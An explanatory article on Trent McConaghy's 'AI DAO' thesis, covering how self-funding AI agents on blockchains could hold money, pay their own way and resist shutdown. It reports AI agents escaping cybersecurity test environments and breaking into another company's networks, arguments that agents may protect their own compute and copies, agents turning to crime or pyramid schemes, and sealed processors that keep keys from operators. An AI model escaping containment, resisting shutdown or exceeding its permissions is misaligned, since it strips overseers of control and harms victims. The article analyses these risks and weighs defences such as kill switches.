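# Trent McConaghy's AI DAO thesis: AIs that own money on a blockchain and cannot be switched off

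## What McConaghy argued

An AI DAO is an artificial intelligence that runs on decentralised computing and storage and controls its own resources. DAO is short for decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that keeps its rules and funds in programs on a blockchain and usually acts on the votes of its members. The term AI DAO comes from Trent McConaghy, an AI researcher who turned to blockchain software. In 2016 he argued that an AI DAO could own itself and grow rich, and that nobody could switch it off. No AI of the time could have run a DAO, so his argument was about what might happen if the two young technologies were combined.

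McConaghy came to the subject from AI. He started in AI research at the Canadian Department of National Defence in 1997, according to CoinDesk's *Trent McConaghy*, and in KuppingerCole's *Trent McConaghy* he says he was still an undergraduate. His first company, ADA, worked on machine creativity, and the chip-software firm Synopsys bought it in 2004. He then took a doctorate at KU Leuven while building Solido, whose software uses AI to help chip designers cope with variations in manufacturing. From 2013 he worked on blockchains, first with ascribe, a platform for digital art, then with BigchainDB, a blockchain database (2015), and Ocean Protocol, a decentralised AI project (2017). So he had a commercial stake in blockchains when he wrote about them. He was also worried about people's place in the future, and his biography from the BigchainDB years, Rise of AI's *Trent McConaghy*, gives his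 long-term goal as helping to ensure that "humanity has a role in an increasingly autonomous world". In his writing on AI DAOs, he sometimes seems to be promoting the idea and sometimes warning about it.

### Blockchains, tokens and DAOs

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and no single party can alter. Bitcoin's blockchain records who holds how much bitcoin. Ethereum's also stores programs, called smart contracts, which run as written and can hold and send money. A person keeps cryptocurrency in a wallet, an account controlled by a secret number called the private key, and anyone who has the key can spend the money.

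Suppose two hundred strangers want to pay for street murals. Each sends $100 in cryptocurrency to a smart contract, which then holds $20,000. In return, each receives a token, a tradable unit on the blockchain that here carries one vote. A painter posts a proposal for an $800 mural. The contract's rules allow a week for voting, and the proposal lapses if it doesn't reach a quorum of forty votes. It receives fifty votes, thirty of them in favour, so the contract automatically sends $800 to the painter's wallet, with no treasurer to approve or block the payment.

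That is a small DAO. *Autonomous Building Cyber-Physical Systems Using Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Ly and Shojaei, 2024) describes the same cycle of proposal, vote and automatic execution. Only the last step is autonomous, because people have to make a decision before the contract can carry it out by itself.

People had discussed DAOs in blockchain circles since about 2013. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) treats most of that early talk as speculation, except for The DAO, which launched on Ethereum in 2016 so that its token holders could fund venture-capital proposals together. McConaghy put its funds at $150 million. According to a University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog post (2018), it held $160 million, and newspapers raved about a fund with no managers, executives or board before an attacker exploited a bug and drained more than $50 million. When McConaghy wrote, a program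 holding a fortune was recent news. Such programs have since become fairly ordinary. Ly and Shojaei cite a count of 2,437 active DAOs in June 2024, 36 of them with more than $100 million each.

### A control loop with its own budget

McConaghy defined the AI DAO in his December 2016 essay "Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence". Most of the essay covers more modest uses of blockchains. Shared control could encourage rival firms to pool their data, an unalterable record could show where a model's training data came from, and a built-in currency could turn data and models into tradable property. The AI DAO is the most speculative item on his list. He described it as an AGI-style control system (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any task a person can) running on decentralised computing and storage. It repeatedly takes inputs, updates its internal state and acts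 on the world, and it has the resources to keep doing so.

A thermostat, like an AI DAO, runs in a loop. It repeatedly reads the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. But the householder pays for the electricity and can disconnect the thermostat. An AI DAO would pay its own bills and run on machines owned by many different people, so it would keep running if one of them withdrew.

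McConaghy's argument does not depend on AI being conscious, since an unconscious program with a budget would satisfy his definition. *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI*, an article from the DAO software company Aragon, credits him with the idea that DAOs could help AI "wake up", which it explains as gaining sentience.

McConaghy argued that AIs and DAOs each supply the other's "missing link". An ordinary AI program has no resources of its own. It runs on the servers of a company that pays for them, keeps the proceeds and can delete the program. An ordinary DAO has resources but cannot decide anything until enough people vote. If an AI replaces the voters and controls the fund, the fund no longer has to wait for people, and the AI no longer needs an owner to pay for its servers. McConaghy called the potential of the combination "multiplicative", which is more a slogan than a measurement.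 The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since each half removes a point at which the other depends on people, but it doesn't establish whether the AI would decide well enough to keep the money.

McConaghy saw a partial precedent in Bitcoin. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 13*, he calls blockchains "incentive machines" and explains that about every ten minutes the Bitcoin network pays new coins (12.5 at the time) to one of its miners, the people whose computers secure it. Each miner's chance of winning is proportional to the security that miner adds. Bitcoin's objective function, the quantity it is built to maximise, is therefore its own security, which people supply because they are paid. Bitcoin has no intelligence and makes no plans, but it shows that software without an owner can pay strangers to keep it running.

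### Routes to an AI DAO

In a separate 2016 essay, "AI DAOs, and Three Paths to Get There", McConaghy described how such a system might come about. This account of the essay relies on Aragon's quotations and summary.

The gentlest route to an AI DAO starts with token holders who are too busy to vote, so proposals lapse for want of a quorum. Each holder solves this by handing voting over to a script. The script can be very simple. Aragon's examples are one that approves only proposals with a seven-day waiting period, and one that rejects any proposal to create more voting tokens, which would dilute the existing ones. Over time the scripts grow more elaborate, and McConaghy imagined some of them running small internal markets to decide how to vote. If every holder in The DAO had done this, he wrote, the result would have been $150 million "under management by AI, that you can't turn off".

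The route is persuasive because no step in it seems to require giving anything up. The last phrase claims too much, though. Holders who let a script vote for them can ordinarily take the vote back, and while they can, they can together switch the fund off, even if they never do. The fund would be out of their control only if the scripts came to own the tokens outright, or if the holders lost their keys or permanently stopped paying attention.

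Fortune (2026) reports that a few large holders, known as "whales", often decide DAO votes, rather than the many small, busy voters that had been expected. A handful of delegations would therefore be enough to put scripts in charge, and withdrawing them would be enough to reverse it. Fortune also reports that the investor Jake Brukhman told a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that, after five years of experiments, governance was happening almost everywhere except on the blockchain. If people make the real decisions in chat rooms and private calls, a voting script controls less than it appears to. Emmet Halm, a DAO entrepreneur whom Aragon interviewed, thought this would hold AI back until it could pass for a charismatic person in a group chat. Language models have lowered that barrier a good deal. Even so, Ly and Shojaei found in 2024 that the few studies of AI as an aid to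 DAO governance had proposed frameworks without putting them into practice.

Aragon also credits McConaghy with the idea that an AI DAO could emerge from a swarm, in which many simple agents become capable through their numbers and connections, as ants do. In Aragon's example, one agent checks cryptocurrency prices, another makes trades, a third drafts proposals to DAOs and a fourth looks for better returns. Together these agents, each of little use alone, make up an asset-management service with no staff.

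Fairhead's *Web3 notes* (2018) contain a longer list of ways to build an AI DAO, taken down at a session on McConaghy's later theme, "Nature 2.0". One can start with a DAO and add AI, start with an AI and add a DAO, turn an online software service into a DAO and then add AI, or begin with a physical service such as Uber. The notes do not name the speaker, so the wording may not be McConaghy's.

An AI inside a DAO is different from an AI DAO. Aragon describes a plug-in that lets an AI trade with a DAO's funds up to a set value. A larger trade triggers a vote, and the members can revoke the AI's permission at any time, so they keep control of the money.

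### From AI millionaires to self-owning cars

In 2017 McConaghy presented the idea at conferences. The abstract of his talk to a Berlin programming audience, in PyVideo's *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*, promises both "mundane yet useful" applications and "the first AI millionaires". A listener at Consensus 2017, a large blockchain conference in New York, described a similar talk in DataRobot's *Blockchain and the End of Humanity*, including its example of an AI that sells digital art and could prove impossible to turn off. The listener was struck that the participants in a blockchain economy need not be human, but saw a threat only if cryptocurrency came to rival state money and records of ordinary property, such as house deeds, moved onto blockchains in large numbers, since until then a rich program would have little to buy.

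"Nature 2.0" (2018) extended the argument from software to physical things. The passages in P2P Foundation's *Nature 2.0*, some of which McConaghy wrote after 2018, centre on a self-driving car that owns itself. It earns fares as a ride-sharing taxi, pays for its fuel and maintenance, and has no owner or driver to support. McConaghy proposed that it pay its monthly profit into a fund on a blockchain, which would share the money equally among everyone who could show some proof of being human. He credited the scheme to JP Doomernik and applied it to trucks, roads and power grids as well. The sums are rough, since they leave out the price of the car and assume fares would stay well above costs even with thousands of other self-owning cars competing for the same passengers.

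He also applied self-ownership to natural features, noting that Colombia, Ohio and New Zealand had recognised rights for rivers or lakes. If such a river had a wallet and an AI to make decisions, it might eventually do without human stewards. Fairhead's notes sketch the steps for a farm: sell tokens to the public, buy the farm with the proceeds, install sensors, place the farm under a DAO, and feed the data to an AI model that hires, fires and invests. They also record the question, "what happens when the roads want to eat the forests?" McConaghy called AI DAOs a "double-edged sword" and presented "Nature 2.0" as the hopeful framing of the idea. In the other framing, people hand control to bots by accident.

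In his later slides, McConaghy switches to the term "sovereign agents" for AI agents that keep themselves running with their own resources and that no person or company can readily stop. One deck starts with agents that sell predictions and trade on an exchange, with their owners' money at stake. It then moves to agents that have no owner and keep the money themselves, followed by sovereign cars, wind farms and forests.

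A second deck, *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies*, matters more for the question of control. In it, McConaghy calls every smart contract sovereign "if no governance", that is, if nobody has kept the power to change it. This condition rules out most DAOs, since their members vote on changes. The safest design for escaping human control would therefore have no voters, unlike the DAO of 2016. Later he dismisses the plan of unplugging a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at every task, arguing that anything so clever is "already sovereign". This argument doesn't depend on a blockchain, since an AI that might be hard to stop because it can outwit people could run on any computer. The 2016 thesis was that an AI, even a quite stupid program, might be hard to stop because of where it runs, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

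### The thesis as three premises

The 2016 thesis rests on three premises. The division is a reconstruction from McConaghy's essays, talks and slides, and the wording is not his.

1. Software can hold money, and spend it without a person's approval.
2. Software can earn more than it costs to run.
3. No single party can stop it.

The AI millionaire of the 2017 talks requires only the first two premises. Its wallet would still hold a million dollars even if a company ran the program on its own servers and could shut it down at any time. But for an AI to own itself in any practical sense, the third premise must also hold, because an operator who can stop the program at will can also dictate what it does with its money.

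Resistance to shutdown depends directly on the third premise. It also depends on money, because running on a decentralised computer costs money. A program that operates at a loss will halt when its funds run out, even if nobody tries to stop it, unless a sympathiser keeps topping up its wallet.

According to Aragon, McConaghy and his team at Ocean Protocol also predicted that people might one day own nothing and rent services from AI DAOs. This much larger prediction requires all three premises. It also requires AI DAOs to outcompete human-owned businesses across most of the economy, which does not follow from the premises.

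The hopeful version, in which self-owning cars fund a basic income, depends on the first two premises for its money and on the third for its permanence. If nobody can stop the car, nobody can divert its payments to themselves, but nobody can correct the payment rule either if it turns out to be wrong.

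## How an AI could earn, hold and own money

McConaghy illustrated the first two premises with a program that sells pictures, according to the DataRobot listener's report of the Consensus 2017 talk. Somebody writes self-executing code that designs digital art and offers it online. A buyer pays in cryptocurrency and receives ownership of the picture's intellectual property. The blockchain records the sale like any other, and the program keeps the money and makes the next picture without anyone's help. Each extra picture costs very little to produce, so the program could make a great many, and McConaghy told his audience that such systems could become AI millionaires.

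The example suits a blockchain because nothing in it is physical. The seller has no studio to rent and nothing to ship. But if one program can make pictures for almost nothing, so can a thousand others, and the price will fall towards the cost of making them. The example also assumes that a picture made by a program carries intellectual property rights and that a program is entitled to sell them, which are legal questions that a blockchain doesn't settle.

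The listener doubted that such wealth would matter much until cryptocurrency could buy real things, such as houses. That is a fair objection to an AI landlord, but an AI that only has to keep running needs much less, mainly computing, storage and access to a model. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point to services that already accept cryptocurrency for these, including OpenRouter, which sells access to language models, and some newer cloud companies. They also mention RentaHuman, a platform where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. A program could therefore pay for its own operation and hire people well before it could buy a house.

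### A key is enough to spend

A bank checks a customer's identity before opening an account, and software has no identity documents. A blockchain doesn't require this check, so a program can create a wallet without anyone's permission. It picks a very large random number as the private key and calculates the wallet's public address from it. To make a payment, the program writes an order and signs it digitally with the key. The computers that keep the blockchain confirm that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large enough, and then they record the payment. They cannot detect whether a person or a program signed the order.

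Qu and colleagues therefore treat a cryptographic wallet as a necessary part of any self-supporting agent, and add that nobody can disable the wallet through the blockchain's own rules. This establishes McConaghy's first premise, that software can hold money and spend it without a person's approval.

The key to a blockchain wallet is only a number, so anyone who copies it has the same power over the money as the program does. The developer may have kept a copy, or the company that runs the server may be able to read it, which is one reason a wallet does not by itself make an AI autonomous. The program can also lose the key. If its memory is wiped and there is no backup, the money stays on the blockchain and nobody can spend it.

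### Who owns the money

An AI that has the private key to a wallet can control the money in it without owning it, because ownership depends on the law. Similarly, a burglar who finds a private key on a scrap of paper can empty the wallet, but the money still belongs to the victim, and a court can order the burglar to return it.

The law does not currently let an AI own anything. Qu and colleagues explain that legal systems do not recognise AI software as a legal actor and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators liable for what it does. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product-liability suit against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. So the art-selling program could not sue a hacker who drained its wallet, and if it paid for a house, nobody could register the deed in its name. The person who started the program probably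 has the best claim to its earnings, but if that person is anonymous or dead, it is hard to say who does. When McConaghy wrote of an AI owning itself, he was describing a situation in which nobody else can exercise ownership in practice, which gives the AI no legal rights.

The law could change. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AIs would run and humans would own. It is in effect a rival to the AI DAO. Like any company, an A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Having AIs as managers would be new, since Delaware, for example, requires a company's directors to be natural persons.

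Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate. Its human owner would give the certificate to a manager AI, which could sign contracts, apply for loans or sell assets, and could give other AIs narrower permissions. Anything done without the certificate would not legally count as an act of the company. The law would also require owners to be identifiable, so an investigator could trace every certified act to a person.

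Suppose the art-selling program were an A-corp. Its owner registers the company and hands over the certificate. The manager AI allows a second AI to list pictures for sale but not to touch the funds. One picture copies a photographer's work, so the photographer sues the A-corp and collects damages from its assets. The owner may also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the copying. The A-corp could also buy a house, because a registrar can enter a company's name on a deed. It gets around the DataRobot listener's objection more directly than a wallet does, but it has a human owner.

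Arbel and colleagues argue that holding an AI's owner responsible is not enough, because AIs make many decisions that no human reviews. They compare the owner to Wal-Mart, which cannot watch every employee all the time. The law can punish a violent employee as well as the employer, and they want it to have a similar influence over AIs through property. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so one that manages a company's assets has a reason to avoid conduct that would make the company pay damages. This argument does not require the AI to be conscious.

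The A-corp proposal works only if AIs keep their resources inside A-corps. An agent with its own wallet could rent servers without ever registering a company, and a judgment against a company would not reach its money. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and look to legal mandates, which governments could enforce, for example, by controlling access to American markets and to computing. By contrast, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime.

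Qu and colleagues consider a more limited legal status, under which a claimant could sue an agent and a court could fine it or order it to carry insurance. They worry that under full personhood, people would release harmful agents and let the agents take the blame. They prefer to attach obligations to the agent's assets, so that a court can freeze or seize its funds, and to also keep the people who enable or profit from it liable. This is hard to reconcile with their own point that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level. In practice, a court would probably have to act where the money leaves the blockchain, at an exchange or a cloud company.

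### Breaking even

McConaghy's second premise is that software can earn more than it costs to run. Qu and colleagues, whose "self-sovereign agent" is close to McConaghy's sovereign agent, put the minimum requirement as an inequality. Over some chosen period, such as a week, an agent funds itself if

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference is the cost of running the AI model. Tools are paid outside services, cloud is rented computing and storage, and transactions are the fees for using a blockchain. Retries are the money wasted on failed attempts. Revenue is an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood.

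The figures below are invented. An art-selling agent makes 300 pictures a week, and each has a 4% chance of selling, so it sells twelve a week on average. In the first case, each picture sells for $15. In the second, competing programs have pushed the price down to $9, and everything else is the same.

| Invented weekly figures | At $15 a picture | At $9 a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue from 12 sales | $180 | $108 |
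| Inference | $60 | $60 |
| Tools | $15 | $15 |
| Cloud | $20 | $20 |
| Transactions, at $1 a sale | $12 | $12 |
| Retries | $18 | $18 |
| Total cost | $125 | $125 |
| Expected result | $55 profit | $17 loss |

The agent breaks even at about $10.42 a picture. At $9 it loses money, and savings of $340 would keep it going for twenty weeks. Even at $15 it needs a reserve in case of bad luck. If only two pictures sell in the first week, it takes in $30 against costs of $115, and it fails if it started with less than $85.

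At $55 a week, the profitable agent would need about 350 years to make $1 million. If it copied itself, 350 copies could in principle make that much in one year, but they would have to find buyers for more than 200,000 pictures.

Breaking even is the second of four levels of independence that Qu and colleagues describe.

1. The agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and money. The sponsor can end it by stopping the process.
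2. The agent holds its own funds and covers its costs. It still depends on a particular host or account, so the host can shut it down however rich it is.
3. The agent can rent new servers and copy itself onto them, along with its keys and memory. Its line survives as long as new copies start faster than others can take them down.
4. The agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and keep the ones that work, so it can cope when prices or platform rules change.

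An AI millionaire could exist at level 2, but McConaghy's third premise, that no single party can stop the program, begins to apply only at level 3.

The earnings of an AI's copies could be handled in three ways. Each copy could have its own wallet and keep everything, which would leave the developer with nothing. All the copies could share one wallet, which the developer set up and can withdraw from. Or each copy could keep a private balance and pay the developer part of any surplus above a threshold. Qu and colleagues expect the last two arrangements to appear first, because they reward the developer. That seems likely, so early self-funding agents would probably have a developer who takes a share of the profit, much as an owner does.

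### What AIs have earned

Botto is the nearest thing so far to McConaghy's artist. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, reports that this "autonomous AI artist" has made millions by selling its art as NFTs, tokens that each stand for a single item, such as a picture. But a DAO of humans manages Botto, and the program does not have the money to itself. The millions are also revenue, not profit, and whether Botto would break even unaided depends on its costs, including whatever work its human managers do.

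Another candidate is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. It is a crypto millionaire according to the headline of a 2025 BBC article cited by Qu and colleagues, though they class it as only partly self-sovereign. They say most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually issuing meme coins, which are joke currencies that rely on publicity. They also cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

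By September 2026 agents were emailing strangers to ask for paid work. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, posted about a message from an agent that was "about 12 days old" and looking for freelance jobs to cover its running costs. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026), a podcast host, says he wrote to the agent and got no answer, perhaps because the publicity had used up its budget. Other agents then wrote to him. One had found his show in a podcast directory and offered to compose theme music for $25. Another, under the name Sarah Kelly, offered an article about what it costs to be an agent, and he paid $5 for a draft and $3 for an expanded version.

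Bronsdon paid the $8 through a credit-card link, not into a cryptocurrency wallet, and the money became credits on iLands, the platform that runs these agents. According to the agent's article, a thousand credits cost about a dollar and a day's activity uses between a few hundred and a few thousand, so $8 would last between a few days and a few weeks if the platform took no cut. When the balance runs out, the agent goes into "Deep Rest", a suspended state that preserves its memory until more credits arrive. The article says the agent's first income was gifts, followed by jobs on the platform. The sale to Bronsdon was its first money from outside, and he bought the piece largely because he was curious about agents. Sales that depend on curiosity may not last once such emails become common.

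These agents are also relevant to a dispute about whether self-funding is too hard. Qu and colleagues concede that the difficulty helps to explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but they argue that it would be enough for an agent to make a profit occasionally or in one narrow field. Deep Rest is a working example of an agent that runs only when it can afford to. But iLands preserves the agent's memory while it isn't running, and an agent with no platform behind it would have to pay someone to do that.

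The best evidence on ordinary paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Qu and colleagues cite that figure as evidence that agents still struggle to earn a living, but it is now well out of date. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

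A rough calculation shows whether an agent could break even. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, values the median project at $200 and says it takes a professional about eleven and a half hours. If every project paid $200, and clients paid in full for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time could expect $5 a project, and one that succeeds 41.3% of the time about $83. In its July tests, the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. An agent that spent $50 on each attempt would therefore have lost heavily in 2025 but would make a profit at the latest success rate. At $150 an attempt, it would still lose money.

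That calculation favors the agent in one respect, because the index supplies the client's brief and files. A self-supporting agent would have to find clients, agree a price and collect the payment. It would also have to judge its own work, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their work. When the center built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge passed nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as the humans had.

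Other evidence suggests treating the 41.3% with caution. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, points out that the index covers a restricted sample of projects and does not measure the share of jobs that AI could take over. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

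An agent that has to support itself can choose its jobs, and the choice matters. The Center for AI Safety found that projects that take people longer are not generally harder for AIs. In its examples, models still fail at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finish other work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art. That speed would keep costs low for both McConaghy's AI artist and its competitors.

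## Whether an AI on a blockchain could be shut down

An agent that works quickly and cheaply may be able to pay for its server, but the server's owner can still turn it off. McConaghy's third premise is that no single party can stop an AI DAO. In 2016 and 2017 he based this on where the AI runs, and in his later slides on how intelligent it is. In *bci/acc*, he replies to people who would keep an AI in a cage and unplug it if it caused problems: "It's smart, so it's decentralized, so you can't unplug."

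### What a blockchain keeps running

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by blockchain researchers from universities and industry, treats a blockchain as one kind of "trusted computer", which aims to run a program exactly as written or to let others check afterwards that it did. The survey looks for integrity (nobody has tampered with the program or its data), availability (it keeps working) and confidentiality (outsiders can't see inside). Blockchains do well on integrity and availability, but they do not by themselves keep anything secret. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other blockchains have had several.

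Blockchains are hard to stop because many computers each run the same program and agree on the result. That repetition also makes running an AI on a blockchain very inefficient. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or part of a word it writes, so a fairly small model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion operations per word. If 10,000 computers all repeated the work, one word would take about 200 trillion operations. In practice, an AI DAO would therefore keep its funds and spending rules on a blockchain and run its model on an ordinary server.

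For the art-selling program of the previous section, the parts would typically be as follows.

| Part | Where it runs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rules that nobody has kept the power to change | Blockchain | No single party |
| Funds in a currency such as ether | Blockchain | No single party, but anyone with the key can spend them |
| Funds in stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of ordinary money | Blockchain | Often the issuer, who can freeze them |
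| The model that makes the pictures | A cloud server or an AI company's service | The cloud company or the AI company |
| The account that advertises them | A social-media site | The site |

McConaghy's phrase about AI "that you can't turn off" is true only of the fund that holds the money. If the cloud company closes the AI program's account, the program stops making pictures, but the money stays where it is. A contract on Ethereum also cannot start itself, because it runs only when somebody sends it a transaction.

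It is also true of AI simple enough to fit inside a contract. The simplest voting scripts on McConaghy's gentlest route to an AI DAO might fit, though few people would call them AI.

### Rented machines and sealed processors

Decentralised computing is meant to free the AI from depending on one cloud company. Many independent owners rent out their machines, and a blockchain handles the payments. The arrangement resembles Bitcoin's but is less mature than the rest of the technology. In his slides, McConaghy labels decentralised storage and smart contracts "Now", but large-scale decentralised computing for AI only "Emerging". Allen and colleagues find that the industry has mostly tried to show that it can train large models this way, and has done too little to compare its costs with those of ordinary data centres.

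The cost of computing matters to an AI that pays its own bills. In the previous section's invented example, the art-selling agent made a profit of $55 a week after spending $60 on running its model. If decentralised computing doubled that $60, the agent would lose $5 a week and eventually run out of money and stop, without anyone shutting it down.

Renting from strangers also creates a security problem, since the owner of a machine could copy the AI's private key or rewrite its program. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, is meant to prevent both. The processor encrypts the sealed memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The program creates its private key inside, where not even its developer can see it. The processor also signs a certificate identifying the exact program it is running, so a customer can check that nobody has replaced it.

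This arrangement still depends on the chip maker, which signs the certificate, and on nobody finding a way to break the seal. It also depends on the owner of the machine, who can't read the program but can still cut the power. So a sealed processor provides confidentiality and integrity but can't guarantee availability. It does prevent the operator from taking the key and keeping the money, as the operator of an ordinary server could. An operator who turns the program off has to leave the money where it is.

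Developers can already use this combination. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, describe a partnership that lets people who build agents with the ElizaOS software run them on Oasis, a blockchain network made up of such sealed environments.

Spore.fun, an experiment that started in late 2024, went further. Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong describe it in *Spore in the Wild* (2025). Its agents used language models, ran in trusted execution environments, and had their own wallets and social-media accounts. Each agent issued a token to raise money for its computing. Successful agents could produce offspring with altered traits, while failed ones were supposed to die out. Closed simulations of artificial life usually produce a burst of novelty and then stall. Hu and Rong asked whether agents that had to support themselves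 among real people and markets might keep evolving, but left the question open.

Spore.fun shows that people can build agents whose keys the builders themselves cannot read. It is much weaker evidence about whether such agents could be shut down, because it was a study of evolution and did not test what would happen if someone tried hard to stop them. The agents still needed working hosts and people to keep buying their tokens, and a social-media company could have closed their accounts.

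### The attack on The DAO

In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the smart contract behind The DAO, the $150 million fund that McConaghy used as his example. The attack drained about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. A member who wanted to leave could withdraw a share of the money, but the contract sent the payment before reducing the member's recorded balance. The attacker used a second contract to request the same payment again before the balance changed. With a recorded balance of 100 ether, for example, the attacker could collect 100 ether repeatedly.

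Nobody could switch the contract off, not even the people who wrote it, but its rules kept withdrawn money in a new "child" DAO for about four weeks before anyone could move it. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that its users must adopt together. The change moved the ether to a new contract, from which The DAO's members could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the fork on 20 July 2016. A minority objected that the results of a contract should stand even when people dislike them. They kept the original blockchain running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the money.

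Part of this supports McConaghy's thesis. No company, court or programmer could stop the contract alone. Stopping it took a month and the agreement of most of the network, and the theft still stood on one version of the blockchain. But many parties acting together can stop a program that "no single party" can stop, and they had undone this attack about five months before he defined the AI DAO in December 2016.

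People can't count on a fork every time. The DAO held about 14% of all ether, so a large part of the community had lost money, and the four-week delay was lucky. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a contract that many wallets made by the company Parity relied on, locking up more than 500,000 ether. A proposal to release the money divided the community, and Ethereum never adopted it. An AI DAO that ran a modest fraud would be even less likely to provoke a fork. A fork also couldn't shut down a model on a server or recover money that the AI had already exchanged for a different currency.

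### Whether a clever AI would escape

Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to decide for oneself, from execution autonomy, the ability to keep running when others want to stop you. A simple smart contract has execution autonomy but no intelligence, while a chatbot on a company's servers may be quite intelligent, but the company can turn it off. McConaghy later argued that enough intelligence will produce execution autonomy.

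For this to happen, the AI must have some reason to spread to other computers. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that an agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to protect its computing, money and copies of itself, because losing them would get in the way of the objective. Marino and Juels similarly argue that cryptocurrency is useful for so many goals that AIs with different aims might all try to acquire it. These are good reasons to expect some agents to behave this way, but they do not show that every clever AI will.

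In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta broke out of the closed environments in which they were taking cybersecurity tests, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). The companies reported the escapes themselves. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in the test environment, reached the internet and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human knowing or approving.

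The agents' weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. Ball points out that someone could have unplugged those computers as a last resort. The agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers. He calls them rogue, because they acted outside human control, but not sovereign, because they still depended on OpenAI's machines. An agent could also be sovereign without being rogue, for example if it covered its own costs by doing honest work.

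These agents could break into another company but stayed in one place, which makes them a counterexample to "It's smart, so it's decentralized". The counterexample may not hold for long, because Ball thinks today's leading systems may already have the abilities that sovereignty requires. McConaghy's reply to proposals for stronger containment is that "humans are gullible", and an AI that persuaded an employee to help it would not need a blockchain.

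Even an AI spread over many computers could run out of money. Ball considers running costs the only limit on replication that is built into AI itself. Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a large language model needs a lot of computing and electricity. He expects competition to push pay for online piecework down to subsistence level, leading some agents to turn to crime. This would weaken the limit, since an agent that steals does not have to earn enough to cover its running costs.

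### Harm that continues after the AI stops

Marino and Juels describe a problem that would remain even if every AI had a reliable off switch. In their example, a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. If the person notices and turns the agent off, the contract still runs and can keep taking money from new victims. The victims may have nobody to sue, since blockchain addresses don't carry names.

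They trace the danger to four properties of cryptocurrencies and smart contracts. No authority controls them, nobody can normally reverse a transaction, people can use pseudonyms, and strangers can make deals without having to trust each other. Human criminals already exploit these properties. AI adds speed, scale and new ways to make mistakes. An agent named Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Another, AIxbt, lost about $100,000 when an attacker gave it a malicious command. Such losses are harder to undo than a mistaken bank payment, which the bank can often reverse.

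People can still intervene at some points. Exchanges can check a customer's identity before turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money, companies that hold keys for their customers can block a payment, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens. Marino and Juels warn that money launderers often get past these controls, and expect that AIs could too.

They want developers to test what an agent can do with a blockchain before releasing it, and regard access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself. They also propose adapting fraud-detection systems to spot agents, and building kill switches into the contracts that agents create. A kill switch would have stopped the pyramid scheme. But it gives someone power over the contract, and McConaghy's condition for a sovereign contract, "if no governance", rules that out. Someone who wanted an unstoppable contract would leave out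 the switch, so kill switches are mainly useful against accidents.

Allen and colleagues also warn that combining AI agents, decentralisation and cryptocurrency could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents". They say researchers still have to work out which threats are realistic and which defences would help. Juels co-edited their survey, so it is not a fully independent confirmation of his paper with Marino.

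### Whether to ban sovereign agents

Ball believes that sovereign agents are inevitable. He says he has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of these agents as performance art or because they are certain that AI cannot be unsafe. He nevertheless opposes a complete ban, which he compares to the War on Drugs. He argues that more sovereign agents would turn to crime if they could not work legally.

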